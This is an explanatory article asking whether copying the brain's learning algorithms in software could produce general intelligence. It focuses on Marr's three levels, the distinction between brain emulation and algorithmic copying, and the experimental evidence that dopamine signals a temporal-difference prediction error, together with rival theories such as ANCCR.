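# Could copying the brain's algorithms in software produce general intelligence?

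## What does it mean to copy a brain's algorithm rather than a brain?

Copying a brain's algorithm means writing software that follows the same learning or processing procedure as the brain, without simulating its cells. An algorithm is a definite series of steps that turns an input into an output, and the same steps can run on different physical systems. So if a brain computes something with an algorithm, a computer could run the same algorithm.

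A few dozen neurons, called the stomatogastric ganglion, generate the rhythm that drives a lobster's stomach. Neuroscientists have had the wiring diagram for decades but still cannot fully explain how the rhythm arises. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, writes in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that a programmer can produce a rhythm with a single line of Python.

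A more ambitious version of the idea is to copy the brain's procedures for learning. For example, certain brain cells that release dopamine fire in a pattern resembling the error term of a known learning algorithm. Some researchers hope that enough such algorithms, written as ordinary code, would together produce a general intelligence, perhaps one able to improve itself.

### Marr's three levels

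The neuroscientist David Marr, who worked on vision, drew the distinction this question depends on. He argued that fully understanding any information-processing machine requires describing it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register (Marr, 1982).

The computational level covers what a machine does and why. A cash register, for example, adds prices rather than multiplying them because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Mathematically, those conditions define addition.

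The algorithmic level describes how the machine adds, including how it represents numbers and what procedure it uses to combine them. Most registers use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry when the sum exceeds nine. Binary digits would also work. Roman numerals would make the job much harder, which shows how much the choice of procedure depends on the representation.

The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out an algorithm. A cash register made of wires and transistors and a child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm. Marr also gave the example of a machine built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that played perfect tic-tac-toe.

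Marr described the levels as only loosely coupled, though some procedures run better on some hardware than on others. A brain has roughly ten thousand connections for each nerve cell, whereas a conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates. Brains are therefore suited to procedures that do many things at once, while computers often do better with procedures that take one step at a time.

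By this standard, the line of Python is not a copy of the lobster's algorithm, because it reproduces the ganglion's output but not the procedure that generates it. That difference hardly matters for a rhythm, but it might for learning, since two procedures that both "learn from reward" can differ greatly in how much experience they need.

Pillow (2024), a critic from within neuroscience, considers Marr's scheme less useful than its supporters hoped and objects that Marr favoured the computational level at the expense of the other two. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers who study mechanisms object instead that the levels are simplified views of one integrated system, not independent layers. An engineer copying a brain therefore cannot simply assume that the algorithm can be separated cleanly from the cells that carry it out.

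### Four projects that people confuse

Phrases like "brain-like AI" cover at least four projects, and evidence about one often turns up in arguments about another.

Whole brain emulation means simulating a particular brain in enough detail, neuron by neuron, to reproduce its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds that the model must produce the behaviour through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. Its example is a language model trained on a person's diary, which may imitate the diarist's style very well. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model will probably invent an answer, whereas a true emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

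Work on brain emulation is still limited to small animals. Researchers have complete wiring maps, or connectomes, for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. In the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, and within days people were posting videos of virtual flies playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Most of those whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and in some the connectome was irrelevant because a flexible program trained on top of it produced the behaviour. The map gives the number of connections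 between neurons, but not the exact strength and delay of each connection or the electrical properties of each cell.

Neuromorphic computing tries to imitate the brain's parts in hardware, though some researchers also use the word "neuromorphic" for ordinary software with extra biological detail. Biological neurons send brief electrical pulses, or spikes, once their input crosses a threshold, and many neuromorphic chips have components that do the same. A common motive is to save energy, since the brain runs on about 20 watts, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*. A spiking chip belongs to Marr's implementation level, and its owner still has to choose an algorithm to run on it.

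Copying the brain's algorithms means copying how it processes information rather than its physical hardware. The standard statement of this approach is *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, all then at the AI company DeepMind. They wanted the brain's goals, algorithms, architectures and representations, and considered the precise biological mechanism less relevant. They contrasted this with neuromorphic computing and with the Blue Brain Project, an effort to reconstruct neural circuits in detail. They treated biological plausibility as "a guide, not a strict requirement".

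They expected two benefits from neuroscience. It might supply algorithms that engineers had not thought of, and it might support algorithms that engineers already had. If the brain turned out to use a known method, that would be a reason to think the method belonged in a general intelligence, and to keep working on it even while its results disappointed. Algorithmic copying therefore need not begin in the brain, since an algorithm that engineers invented first can still count as one that brains and machines share.

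Loose inspiration is the most common of the four and depends least on getting the biology right. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and later artificial networks developed from that idea. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that the original framework was "complete rubbish" as an account of nervous systems. The framework was still productive. Convolutional networks, the image-recognition programs that detect edges first and larger shapes later, are based on a simplified version of what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual cortex of cats, but they would recognise faces just as well if those findings had been wrong. In algorithmic copying, it matters whether the brain really runs the procedure, because the brain's success is the main reason to expect the software to succeed.

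### Networks, rewards and language models

An artificial neural network is a program with many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on an output. Training changes the weights to improve the network's answers. In a network with many layers, it is hard to work out which weights should change. This is called the credit assignment problem. The standard solution is backpropagation, a method that passes error signals backwards through the layers and did not come directly from neuroscience.

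In reinforcement learning, a learner uses rewards to learn which situations and actions lead to more reward later. Many such learners estimate value, the total future reward they predict from their present situation. Temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects each estimate using the reward received and the next estimate, so the learner doesn't have to wait for the final outcome. Hassabis and colleagues trace this family of methods to research on how animals learn by conditioning.

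The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science applies Marr's three levels to a reinforcement-learning program. The computational level is the goal of maximising total reward, the algorithmic level is temporal-difference (TD) learning with a particular kind of network, and the implementation level is the graphics chips. A brain could share the program's goal and algorithm even if its hardware is nothing like the chips.

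Today's leading AI systems are based on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and usually train further with feedback and rewards. Most of their design is only loosely inspired by the brain, although the later training often uses reinforcement learning, which has a closer connection to the brain.

### The learner, the lessons and the drives

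A learning algorithm is the rule by which experience changes a system, and it is separate from what the system learns. A neural network's training rule may fit on a page but can produce billions of weights. Similarly, a perfect copy of whatever algorithm a Portuguese speaker's brain used to learn the language would not include any knowledge of Portuguese.

Byrnes emphasizes the distinction between copying a brain's algorithm and copying a brain. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, part of his series on brain-like AI, compares several large brain structures to a memory that starts out empty, so they are not useful at birth but become very useful later. The next part, *Two subsystems*, estimates that over 90% of the brain learns from scratch.

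The remainder supplies innate drives, the genetically specified rewards, reflexes and biases that steer what an animal learns, such as those that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. In software, the nearest equivalent is the reward function, the code that scores what happens to the learner. Without it, a reinforcement learner has no goal. Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games but would produce random moves forever if its reward were fixed at zero. A copied learning algorithm is therefore only part of a working mind. Its builders would also have to supply experience and some substitute for the drives, and they could choose drives that no animal has.

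Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between learning and inheritance. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker hold that evolution gave the cortex specialised modules, and other researchers compare evolution to a long training run before birth. If either group is right, copying only the learning rule would leave out much of what makes human learning work.

### A short guide to the brain

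A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and some 100 trillion connections between them. Five parts matter most for what follows.

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain and is central to perception, planning and language. The striatum lies beneath it, deep in the forebrain, and is part of a group of structures called the basal ganglia. It receives dopamine, and neuroscientists think it stores values and helps select actions. The hippocampus, on the inner side of the temporal lobe, records individual experiences quickly, often after a single exposure. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, is best known for making movements smooth and accurate. Dopamine neurons are a small population of cells, mostly in the midbrain, whose long branches deliver dopamine to the striatum and parts of the cortex. Many innate drives originate in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

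In 1999 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that the cerebellum specialises in supervised learning, the basal ganglia in reinforcement learning, and the cortex in unsupervised learning. *Chapter 1. Introduction*, a teaching text from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, reproduces his proposal. In supervised learning, the learner is told the correct answer or its error, while unsupervised learning finds patterns in data without answers or rewards. The proposal appeals to engineers because computer science already has a large literature on each of the three kinds of learning.

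### General intelligence and self-improvement

General intelligence here means the ability to learn and carry out almost any cognitive task people can, including unfamiliar ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with that ability. Definitions vary considerably. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by whether the system can already do the tasks or can learn to do them, and by how wide a range of tasks counts.

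Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), define AGI as a machine that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score machines with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The AI researcher François Chollet judges a system by how efficiently it acquires new skills. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter use the broadest criterion, which covers goals in any environment that a computer could in principle generate.

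How general intelligence is defined affects whether copying a learning algorithm could produce it. A newly copied algorithm, like a newborn, would fail any test of what a well-educated adult can do, but it might still meet a definition based on the ability to learn.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to drop the term AGI because, they argue, humans are not general. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, would lose to a good chess program. Demis Hassabis, of DeepMind, has answered that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of any of these. The target for a copy is the human range of abilities, whether or not "general" is the right word for it.

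Byrnes's practical example of general intelligence is founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. In the 2026 revision of the series, he also argues that brain-like algorithms can certainly reach AGI, because by definition they can do every intelligent thing that humans do. That definition is reasonable, but it leaves open whether anyone can identify those algorithms and whether the ones already known are more than a small part of them.

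"Self-improvement" has at least three senses. A system can improve by learning, as a chess player does with practice. It can learn how to learn, so that each new skill takes less time than the last. Or it can redesign the algorithm by which it learns. People do a lot of the first and some of the second, but nobody has yet rewritten their own brain's learning rules. A program with access to its own source code could try to rewrite its learning algorithm.

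## How does temporal-difference learning work, and why is dopamine thought to carry it out?

Temporal-difference (TD) learning grew out of the psychology of conditioning and early work on machine learning, years before anyone compared it with dopamine. The order matters because nobody designed the method to fit the recordings of dopamine neurons that it later matched.

### Learning from surprise

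Around 1900, Ivan Pavlov showed that if food regularly follows a neutral cue, such as the sound of a bell, a dog will start to salivate at the cue. Psychologists at first assumed that animals link any two events that happen close together in time.

In the late 1960s Leon Kamin found an exception in rats, which psychologists call blocking. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, the experimenter plays a sound along with the light and gives the same food. After many pairings, the rat still expects food when it sees the light but not when it hears the sound alone. The sound came just before the food every time, so closeness in time can't be enough for learning. The rat seems to learn only when the food surprises it, and the light already predicted the food.

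Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into an equation in 1972. Their rule, which Braun (2021) sets out in a lecture, first adds up the reward that the animal expects from all the cues:

v = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

Here u is 1 for a cue that is present and 0 for one that is absent, w is the reward the animal expects from that cue, and v is the total. The prediction error, δ, is the reward that arrives, r, minus the reward expected:

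δ = r − v

After the trial, each cue that was present has its w changed in proportion to the error:

change in w = α × δ × u

The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single trial moves the animal's expectations.

Blocking follows from the arithmetic. After the first stage of training, the light's w is 1 and the sound's is 0. When both appear, v is 1, the reward is 1 and δ is 0, so the sound's w stays at 0. If both cues had been new, δ would have been 1 at first and both weights would have increased.

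However, as Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) explain in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, the rule treats a whole trial as one event, so it can't predict when in the trial a reward will come. It also fails to explain second-order conditioning, in which an animal starts responding to a new cue just because it comes before an old cue that already predicts food. No food arrives on those trials, so the rule can't raise the new cue's w.

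### Correcting one prediction with the next

The machine learning researchers Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the rule to sequences of events over time. They published the first versions in the early 1980s, and Sutton presented TD learning as a general method of prediction in 1988. Engineers face the same problem of delayed results as animals do, and by the mid-1990s they were using the method for tasks such as playing backgammon.

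A chess player who loses a queen can learn before the game ends that the last move was bad, because the position already looks worse. Temporal-difference (TD) learning also uses changes in the expected outcome to learn before the final outcome is known.

The quantity it predicts is value. In the notation of Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, the true value at time t is:

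V(t) = E[r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and r(t+1) is the reward one step later. E means the average over many repetitions. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 when it is one step away and 0.81 when it is two steps away. If γ is 1, there is no discounting.

Everything after the first term in that sum is just γ times the value at the next step. So if a learner's predictions are accurate, V(t) will equal r(t) + γV(t+1) on average. Any difference between the two is the TD error:

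δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

From here on, V means the learner's current estimate of value, which may be wrong. V(t) is the old prediction, V(t+1) is the new one, and δ(t) is positive if things have turned out better than the learner predicted. The learner then corrects the old prediction:

V(t) ← V(t) + αδ(t)

The arrow means "replace with", and α is again the learning rate.

This procedure can use one guess to correct another because the rewards themselves are real. Predictions made just before a reward become accurate first, and earlier predictions then improve by comparison with them. Mathematicians have proved that under certain conditions the estimates settle on the true values. One of the method's main assumptions is that what happens next depends only on the present situation, not on how the learner got there.

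### A worked example

Suppose a cue appears without warning, a short wait follows, and then a reward of 1 arrives. The learning rate is 0.5 and there is no discounting, so γ is 1. The learner has one value for the cue and one for the wait, both starting at 0. The value before the cue stays at 0 because the learner cannot predict when the cue will come.

Each trial has three errors:

- The error at the cue is the cue's value minus 0.
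- The error at the start of the wait is the wait's value minus the cue's value. It corrects the cue's value.
- The error at the reward is 1 minus the wait's value, because no further reward follows. It corrects the wait's value.

| Trial | Value of cue beforehand | Value of wait beforehand | Error at cue | Error at start of wait | Error at reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
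| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After full learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After full learning, reward omitted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On trial 1 the reward is completely unexpected, and the learner adds half of the error to the value of the wait. On trial 2 the learner reaches the wait, which is now worth 0.5. That is more than it predicted at the cue, so it raises the cue's value to 0.25. The cue itself first produces an error on trial 3.

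In every rewarded trial the three errors add up to 1. Learning moves the surprise to the earliest sign that a reward is coming, rather than removing it. If the reward then fails to arrive, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

The same equations explain second-order conditioning. If a new cue comes just before the fully trained cue, the error when the trained cue appears is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the new cue gains value even though no reward follows.

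### Schultz's monkeys

The neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz had spent years recording from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a small light signaled the monkey to touch a lever for a drop of fruit juice. Before training, most neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light came on, and the neurons fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice.

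When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing rate dropped well below its usual level at the moment when the juice normally came, more than a second after the light. Nothing had happened at that moment, so the cells must have been receiving a prediction of when the juice was due. The three findings match the first row and the last two rows of the table.

Schultz and colleagues reported that between 55 and 80% of dopamine neurons responded in these ways. The cells reacted alike to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice, but a puff of air to the hand did not set off the same burst. Their signal therefore resembled a single number for how much better or worse things are than expected, with no information about what has happened. The theorists Peter Dayan and Read Montague recognised that number as the TD error. Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that journals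 had rejected an earlier paper on the primate data seven times before it came out in 1996.

The 1997 paper included a working model that kept time by representing each cue as a row of signals, each active at one particular delay after the cue began. Each signal had a weight, and the weights of the active signals added up to the current prediction. Each weight changed by the learning rate times the TD error at the moment its signal was active. In a simulation with cues at steps 10 and 20 and a reward at step 60, the error moved from the reward to the first cue, and leaving out the reward partway through training produced a large negative error. The model also made new predictions. For example, if a trained monkey saw the first of two lights but not the second, its dopamine neurons should fire less when the second light was due.

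The same signal could also guide behaviour. A rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze may not hit the dead end until many steps later, and it then has to work out which turn was wrong. If the rat has learned a value for each place in the maze, a bad turn produces a negative error straight away. The rat can then simply repeat actions that raise dopamine and avoid those that lower it.

The paper also identified a large gap for anyone who wants to copy the algorithm. The row of timed signals was invented for convenience, and the paper states that "virtually nothing is known" about how the brain represents a stimulus over time. The equations specify how to correct a prediction but not how to divide the world into the situations that predictions are about. An engineer can choose that division by hand for a simple task, but an animal has to work it out itself.

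The simplest choice, a row of timed signals, predicts that the neurons will dip at the usual time of the juice even if it has already come. When the monkeys got juice half a second early, their neurons responded to it but did not dip at the usual time, which is a reason to doubt that choice. Starkweather and Uchida (2021), in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, favour a version in which the animal estimates the probability of being in each possible situation. Once the juice has come, the animal infers that the trial is over and stops expecting more. This version keeps the TD error but requires the animal to have some model of the task.

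Firing rates also represent the error imperfectly. Dopamine neurons fire only a few times a second at rest, so they can speed up much more than they can slow down. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, showed that this asymmetry can mislead experimenters. If rewards are unpredictable and experimenters average the errors over many trials, the large positive errors outweigh the compressed negative ones, and the average firing rate appears to climb during the wait for the reward.

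### Blocking in monkeys

The early recordings did not rule out a simpler explanation, that dopamine neurons start responding to any cue that often comes before juice. Blocking can distinguish this explanation from temporal-difference learning, because the blocked cue comes before a reward just as often as a cue that the animal learns about.

Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001) ran this test in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, using two monkeys and four pictures. In the first stage, juice followed picture A but not picture B. In the second, the monkeys saw A together with X, and B together with Y, and got juice after both pairs. The juice was unsurprising after A and X, because A already predicted it, but surprising after B and Y. Finally, the experimenters showed X and Y each on its own, without juice.

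X and Y had been paired with juice the same number of times. In the two seconds after Y appeared, though, the monkeys licked at the juice spout for a median of 323 milliseconds, compared with zero after X. Eye tracking showed that they had looked at X, so they hadn't missed it.

The neurons followed the same pattern. Of the 85 dopamine neurons tested, 39 responded to Y but not to X, and none responded only to X. Thirty neurons fired less when no juice followed Y, but only one did when no juice followed X. But 16 neurons responded to both pictures. Thirteen of those had also responded to B before it was ever paired with juice, which suggests that some cells react briefly to anything that resembles a rewarded picture.

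The experiment also detected the error during learning. Early in the second stage, 19 of 38 neurons responded to the surprising juice after B and Y, compared with 9 after A and X. The dopamine response was therefore mostly limited to the cases where learning happened. However, some other process could have caused both the learning and the dopamine.

### Creating an error with light

Optogenetics let researchers test whether dopamine bursts cause learning. They insert a gene for a light-sensitive protein into chosen neurons, then switch those cells on or off with a laser. If a burst of dopamine is the error signal that drives learning, an artificial burst should make an animal learn about a cue it would otherwise ignore.

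Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tried this with rats. The rats first learned that a sound meant sugar water. The researchers then presented a flashing light with the sound and gave the same sugar water, so learning about the light should have been blocked. But each time a rat received the sugar water, a laser activated its dopamine neurons with 20 pulses over one second.

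Two control groups had the same training, except that rats in one lacked the light-sensitive protein and rats in the other received the laser pulses between trials. A day later, all the rats saw the flashing light alone, with no sugar or laser. On the first trial, the rats whose dopamine neurons had fired with the sugar spent clearly more time at the sugar port than either control group. The effect faded quickly when no sugar came, and the difference averaged over all three trials fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

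A second set of experiments tested negative errors. When sugar stops coming, rats normally lose interest in its cue, and the dip in dopamine is supposed to teach them to. Steinberg and colleagues used a laser to activate the dopamine neurons for three seconds when the sugar was due, which should have filled in the dip. Those rats kept going to the port much more than the controls did, even the next day without the laser. They still went less than they originally had, so either the laser didn't cancel the dip completely or other circuits also weakened the response.

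The simplest explanation is that the laser produced an artificial prediction error. It doesn't seem to have made the sugar water taste better, because when the researchers gave rats two flavours and paired the laser with one of them, the rats didn't come to prefer that flavour. The trained rats also didn't spend extra time at the port before the cue, as they would have if they had just grown fond of the place.

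Switching the neurons off has the opposite effect. Starkweather and Uchida describe an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which rats learned that each of two cues meant three food pellets. When both cues appeared together, the rats received the six pellets they expected, so there should have been no error. But the researchers silenced dopamine neurons while the rats ate the last three pellets, and the rats later responded less to one of the cues, as if the meal had fallen short of what they expected. Manipulating dopamine neurons also changes learning in monkeys. According to the review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, adding laser stimulation to a juice reward made dopamine neurons respond more strongly to the reward's cue, and the monkeys came to prefer that cue within 20 to 25 repetitions.

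### Watching the signal move

Most of the blocking results would also fit the older Rescorla-Wagner rule, which uses a prediction error but does not represent time within a trial. The evidence for TD learning in particular comes from how the dopamine signal changes during a trial.

One test used a multi-step task in which a monkey's chance of reward rose towards the end. In this task, the TD error at each step depends on the sum of several future rewards. Dopamine responses closely followed the calculated errors, and the review *Updating dopamine reward signals* described this as the most complete match with the TD model up to that time.

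A harder test was whether dopamine also signals an error during the wait between the cue and the reward. In the worked example, the error moves back through the wait from the reward to the cue, and on trial 2 half of it falls during the wait. For many years, researchers saw the dopamine response shrink at the reward and grow at the cue, with nothing obvious in between. In one mouse study, *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling in ventral and posterior striatum*, the response to an expected reward shrank within a single session, but the response to the cue took weeks of training to grow. Simple TD models don't easily explain such a long delay between the two changes.

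The absence of a gradual shift did not refute TD learning as a whole, because in some versions the error can jump straight to the cue. These versions keep a short memory of recent situations and correct all their values at once when a reward arrives. But a gradual shift would be good evidence for the basic version, since few other theories predict it.

In *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses*, Amo, Matias and colleagues (2022) recorded dopamine neurons in mice that were learning for the first time that an odour predicted water. The activity moved back from the water to the odour through the times in between, in both the cells' firing and the release of dopamine in the lower part of the striatum.

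In Harvard MCB's *Uchida Lab Connects Machine Learning Theory to Biological Brains*, the researchers say earlier studies probably missed the shift because they used experienced animals. A mouse that has already learned several odours tends to treat any new odour as a possible sign of water, so its dopamine neurons respond to the cue from the start. In well-trained mice, the team could find the shift only by analysing each animal carefully. This explanation is plausible, but it also means the clearest evidence for the basic algorithm comes from an animal's initial training.

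### A circuit that subtracts

None of these experiments explained how the brain calculates the error. The 1997 paper had listed what a nervous system would need: a measure of reward, a signal for how the prediction is changing, a place to add the two, and a way to send the result to wherever the brain stores its predictions. The signal for the changing prediction requires subtracting an old prediction from a new one.

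Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, a preprint from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, traced that subtraction to a connection between dopamine neurons and D1 neurons. D1 neurons are one of the two main cell types in the striatum and are named after the dopamine receptor they carry. The team worked mostly on the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum.

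A natural reward sets off learning all over the brain, so the team first replaced it with a narrower signal. Mice smelled an odour, and on three trials out of four a laser then made dopamine fibres in the accumbens release about as much dopamine as a drop of water would. Over many days, dopamine came to follow the familiar pattern, rising at the odour, rising less at the expected laser pulse and dipping when the pulse didn't come. The D1 neurons responded more and more to the odour, but not to the dopamine itself, which is how a stored value should behave. The striatum's other main cell type, the D2 neuron, showed no such change.

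In the key experiment, the team reversed the direction. They used light to activate D1 neurons in mice that had not learned the task and watched what the dopamine neurons did. The result depends on two effects that arrive at different times:

1. When D1 neurons become active, they quickly excite the dopamine neurons.
2. A moment later, the same D1 activity inhibits the dopamine neurons.
3. At any instant, the dopamine neurons are therefore receiving excitation from what the D1 neurons are doing now and inhibition from what they were doing shortly before.
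4. The balance is roughly the present value minus the recent value, which is the subtraction in the TD error.

So if D1 activity suddenly rises, dopamine jumps because the inhibition hasn't arrived yet. If D1 activity stops, the excitation ends first, and the remaining inhibition makes dopamine dip. Dopamine followed the TD error in all seven stimulation patterns tested, including steady trains and rising and falling ramps. A model with one subtraction predicted dopamine release well in data it wasn't fitted to (R² = 0.81, where 1 is perfect). A model with no subtraction did worse, and additional subtractions didn't help.

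The most revealing result came from steady stimulation, during which dopamine settled slightly below its resting level, and further below when the stimulation was stronger. TD learning with discounting predicts this. If γ is 0.9 and the value stays at 1 with no reward, the error at each step is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, whereas a plain subtraction would give zero. The error is negative because value should rise as a reward gets closer, and here it stays level.

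In the circuit, the inhibition is somewhat stronger than the excitation, and their ratio sets γ. The team estimated γ at 0.53 per second, which would make a reward one second away worth about half as much as an immediate one. One earlier study of mice found 0.56, but another found about 0.9. The ratio might help explain why some animals are more impatient than others, though nobody has tested whether changing it changes an animal's patience.

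Because the mice had not been trained, the subtraction must be wired in rather than learned. Together the two experiments point to a loop in which dopamine strengthens the D1 neurons' response to whatever came before it, the D1 neurons hold the resulting value, and the dopamine neurons calculate how that value is changing. Campbell and colleagues also checked that the loop matters for ordinary rewards. When they used a drug to silence the accumbens in mice that had learned to expect water after an odour, dopamine neurons responded less to the odour and much more to the expected water, as if it were a surprise. Their response to unexpected water didn't change.

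D1 neurons are inhibitory, so they probably excite dopamine neurons indirectly, by inhibiting other cells that normally suppress dopamine activity, but the team has not identified the route. The effects of the artificial training were also weak, with the odour response and the dip only about 5% as large as the response to an unexpected drop of water.

In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Mesa (2026) collected reactions from other researchers. Kauê Costa, a dopamine researcher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, noted that the training changed the mice's facial movements, and that showing a change in their choices would make a stronger case. The mice were also awake, so other parts of the brain could have contributed. Nathaniel Daw of Princeton called it "a really beautiful study" but pointed out that nobody knows how the brain decides what a reward is worth.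 This value is the r(t) in the equation, and the newly described circuit doesn't supply it.

Uchida doesn't claim that all reward learning depends on TD learning, or even on dopamine. Vijay Namboodiri has proposed a rival theory in which dopamine helps animals work out what caused a reward. He accepts that the circuit computes a difference over time but says the finding does not "totally rule out" his theory.

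## Is a temporal-difference error really what dopamine signals?

Namboodiri is one of several researchers who accept most of the recordings but disagree about what the signal is for. Others hold that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns, or how vigorously it moves. These theories predict almost the same bursts and dips in a task with one cue and one reward, so telling them apart requires experiments where their predictions differ.

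### Searching backwards for a cause

A person who feels sick soon after eating at a new restaurant will probably blame the restaurant. They noticed something important and then searched their memory for a cause, without having made a prediction while eating. Namboodiri uses this example in The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories* to explain the ANCCR model (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). His laboratory developed the model and first tested it against TD learning in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022).

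A TD learner estimates how much reward follows a cue. An ANCCR learner estimates how often the cue came before a reward, and it updates that estimate only when a reward arrives. It can then work out the forward prediction with Bayes' rule:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

The forward probability, P(reward | cue), is the probability that a reward follows the cue, and the backward probability, P(cue | reward), is the probability that the cue came before a given reward. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times, food follows it 10 times, and food never comes without the tone. The forward probability is then 10% and the backward probability is 100%.

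The full model works in continuous time:

1. Each cue leaves a memory trace that fades.
2. When a reward arrives, the learner compares the strength of each cue's trace at that moment with its average strength. A cue with an unusually strong trace is a possible cause.
3. Bayes' rule turns this backward association into a forward one.
4. The learner combines the two and subtracts whatever other cues already explain.

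In this theory, dopamine conveys the resulting score, which marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning. An unexplained reward gets a high score and a well-explained reward gets a low one, so the signal often resembles a TD error.

In one test, mice new to the task got drops of sugar water at random times. An unpredictable reward should produce a large TD error from the start, but the dopamine response grew with experience.

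Uchida answered in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* that the 2022 tests covered only simple versions of TD learning. In 2020 his group had mice move through a virtual corridor towards a reward, then suddenly teleported them closer to it or further away. Dopamine briefly jumped or dropped, as it should if it follows moment-to-moment changes in value. Uchida says ANCCR doesn't produce this pattern, and doesn't naturally explain why dopamine dips further when a 90% likely reward fails to arrive than when a 10% likely one does.

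Uchida also thinks the contrast between looking forwards and looking backwards is exaggerated, because a TD learner uses each error to correct the values of past situations. The clearer difference is that TD learning stores expected reward, which it updates continually, while ANCCR stores probable causes, which it updates after important events.

### Extra water, with and without warning

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment designed to distinguish between the two theories. Mice learned that water followed odour A three times out of four and never followed odour B. The remaining trials had neither odour nor water. The researchers then gave one group water without warning on three-quarters of these empty trials. A second group got the same extra water, but always after a new odour,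 C.

In both groups, odour A became a weaker predictor of water. At first, the chance of water was 0.75 after odour A and 0 on other trials. The extra water raised the chance on other trials to 0.5, so the difference fell from 0.75 to 0.25. If learning depended only on that difference, both groups should have responded less to odour A.

Only the mice that got the extra water without warning licked less after odour A. The dopamine response to odour A fell in both groups, but it fell less in the mice that smelled odour C before the extra water. The paper's abstract describes the response in that group as unchanged, but the measurements show a clear decrease.

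TD learning can explain the pattern because the error at a cue is roughly the value just after it minus the value just before it. If odour A is worth 0.7 and the wait before it is worth 0.1, the error is 0.6. If water can also arrive without warning, the value of the wait might rise to 0.4. The error at odour A then falls to 0.3, even though odour A predicts as much water as before. If an odour always precedes the extra water, that water is further off in time during the wait and adds less to the wait's value.

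This explanation requires the model to represent the time between trials. Qian and colleagues compared four ways of doing so:

| How the model represents the wait | Response to odour A after unannounced water | Response to odour A after announced water |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | No change | No change |
| A separate state for every moment | Falls | Falls about as much |
| One state for the whole wait | Falls | Falls less |
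| Two hidden states, early and late | Falls | Falls less |
| *Measured dopamine* | *Falls* | *Falls less* |

The model with one state matched the sizes of the responses only if future rewards lost value faster than earlier experiments had found. In the model with two hidden states, the mouse can't tell exactly how long it has been waiting, but as time passes it becomes more confident that another trial is about to start. This model also predicted the licking after odour B. In the condition with unannounced water, mice stopped licking when they smelled odour B and gradually started again several seconds later.

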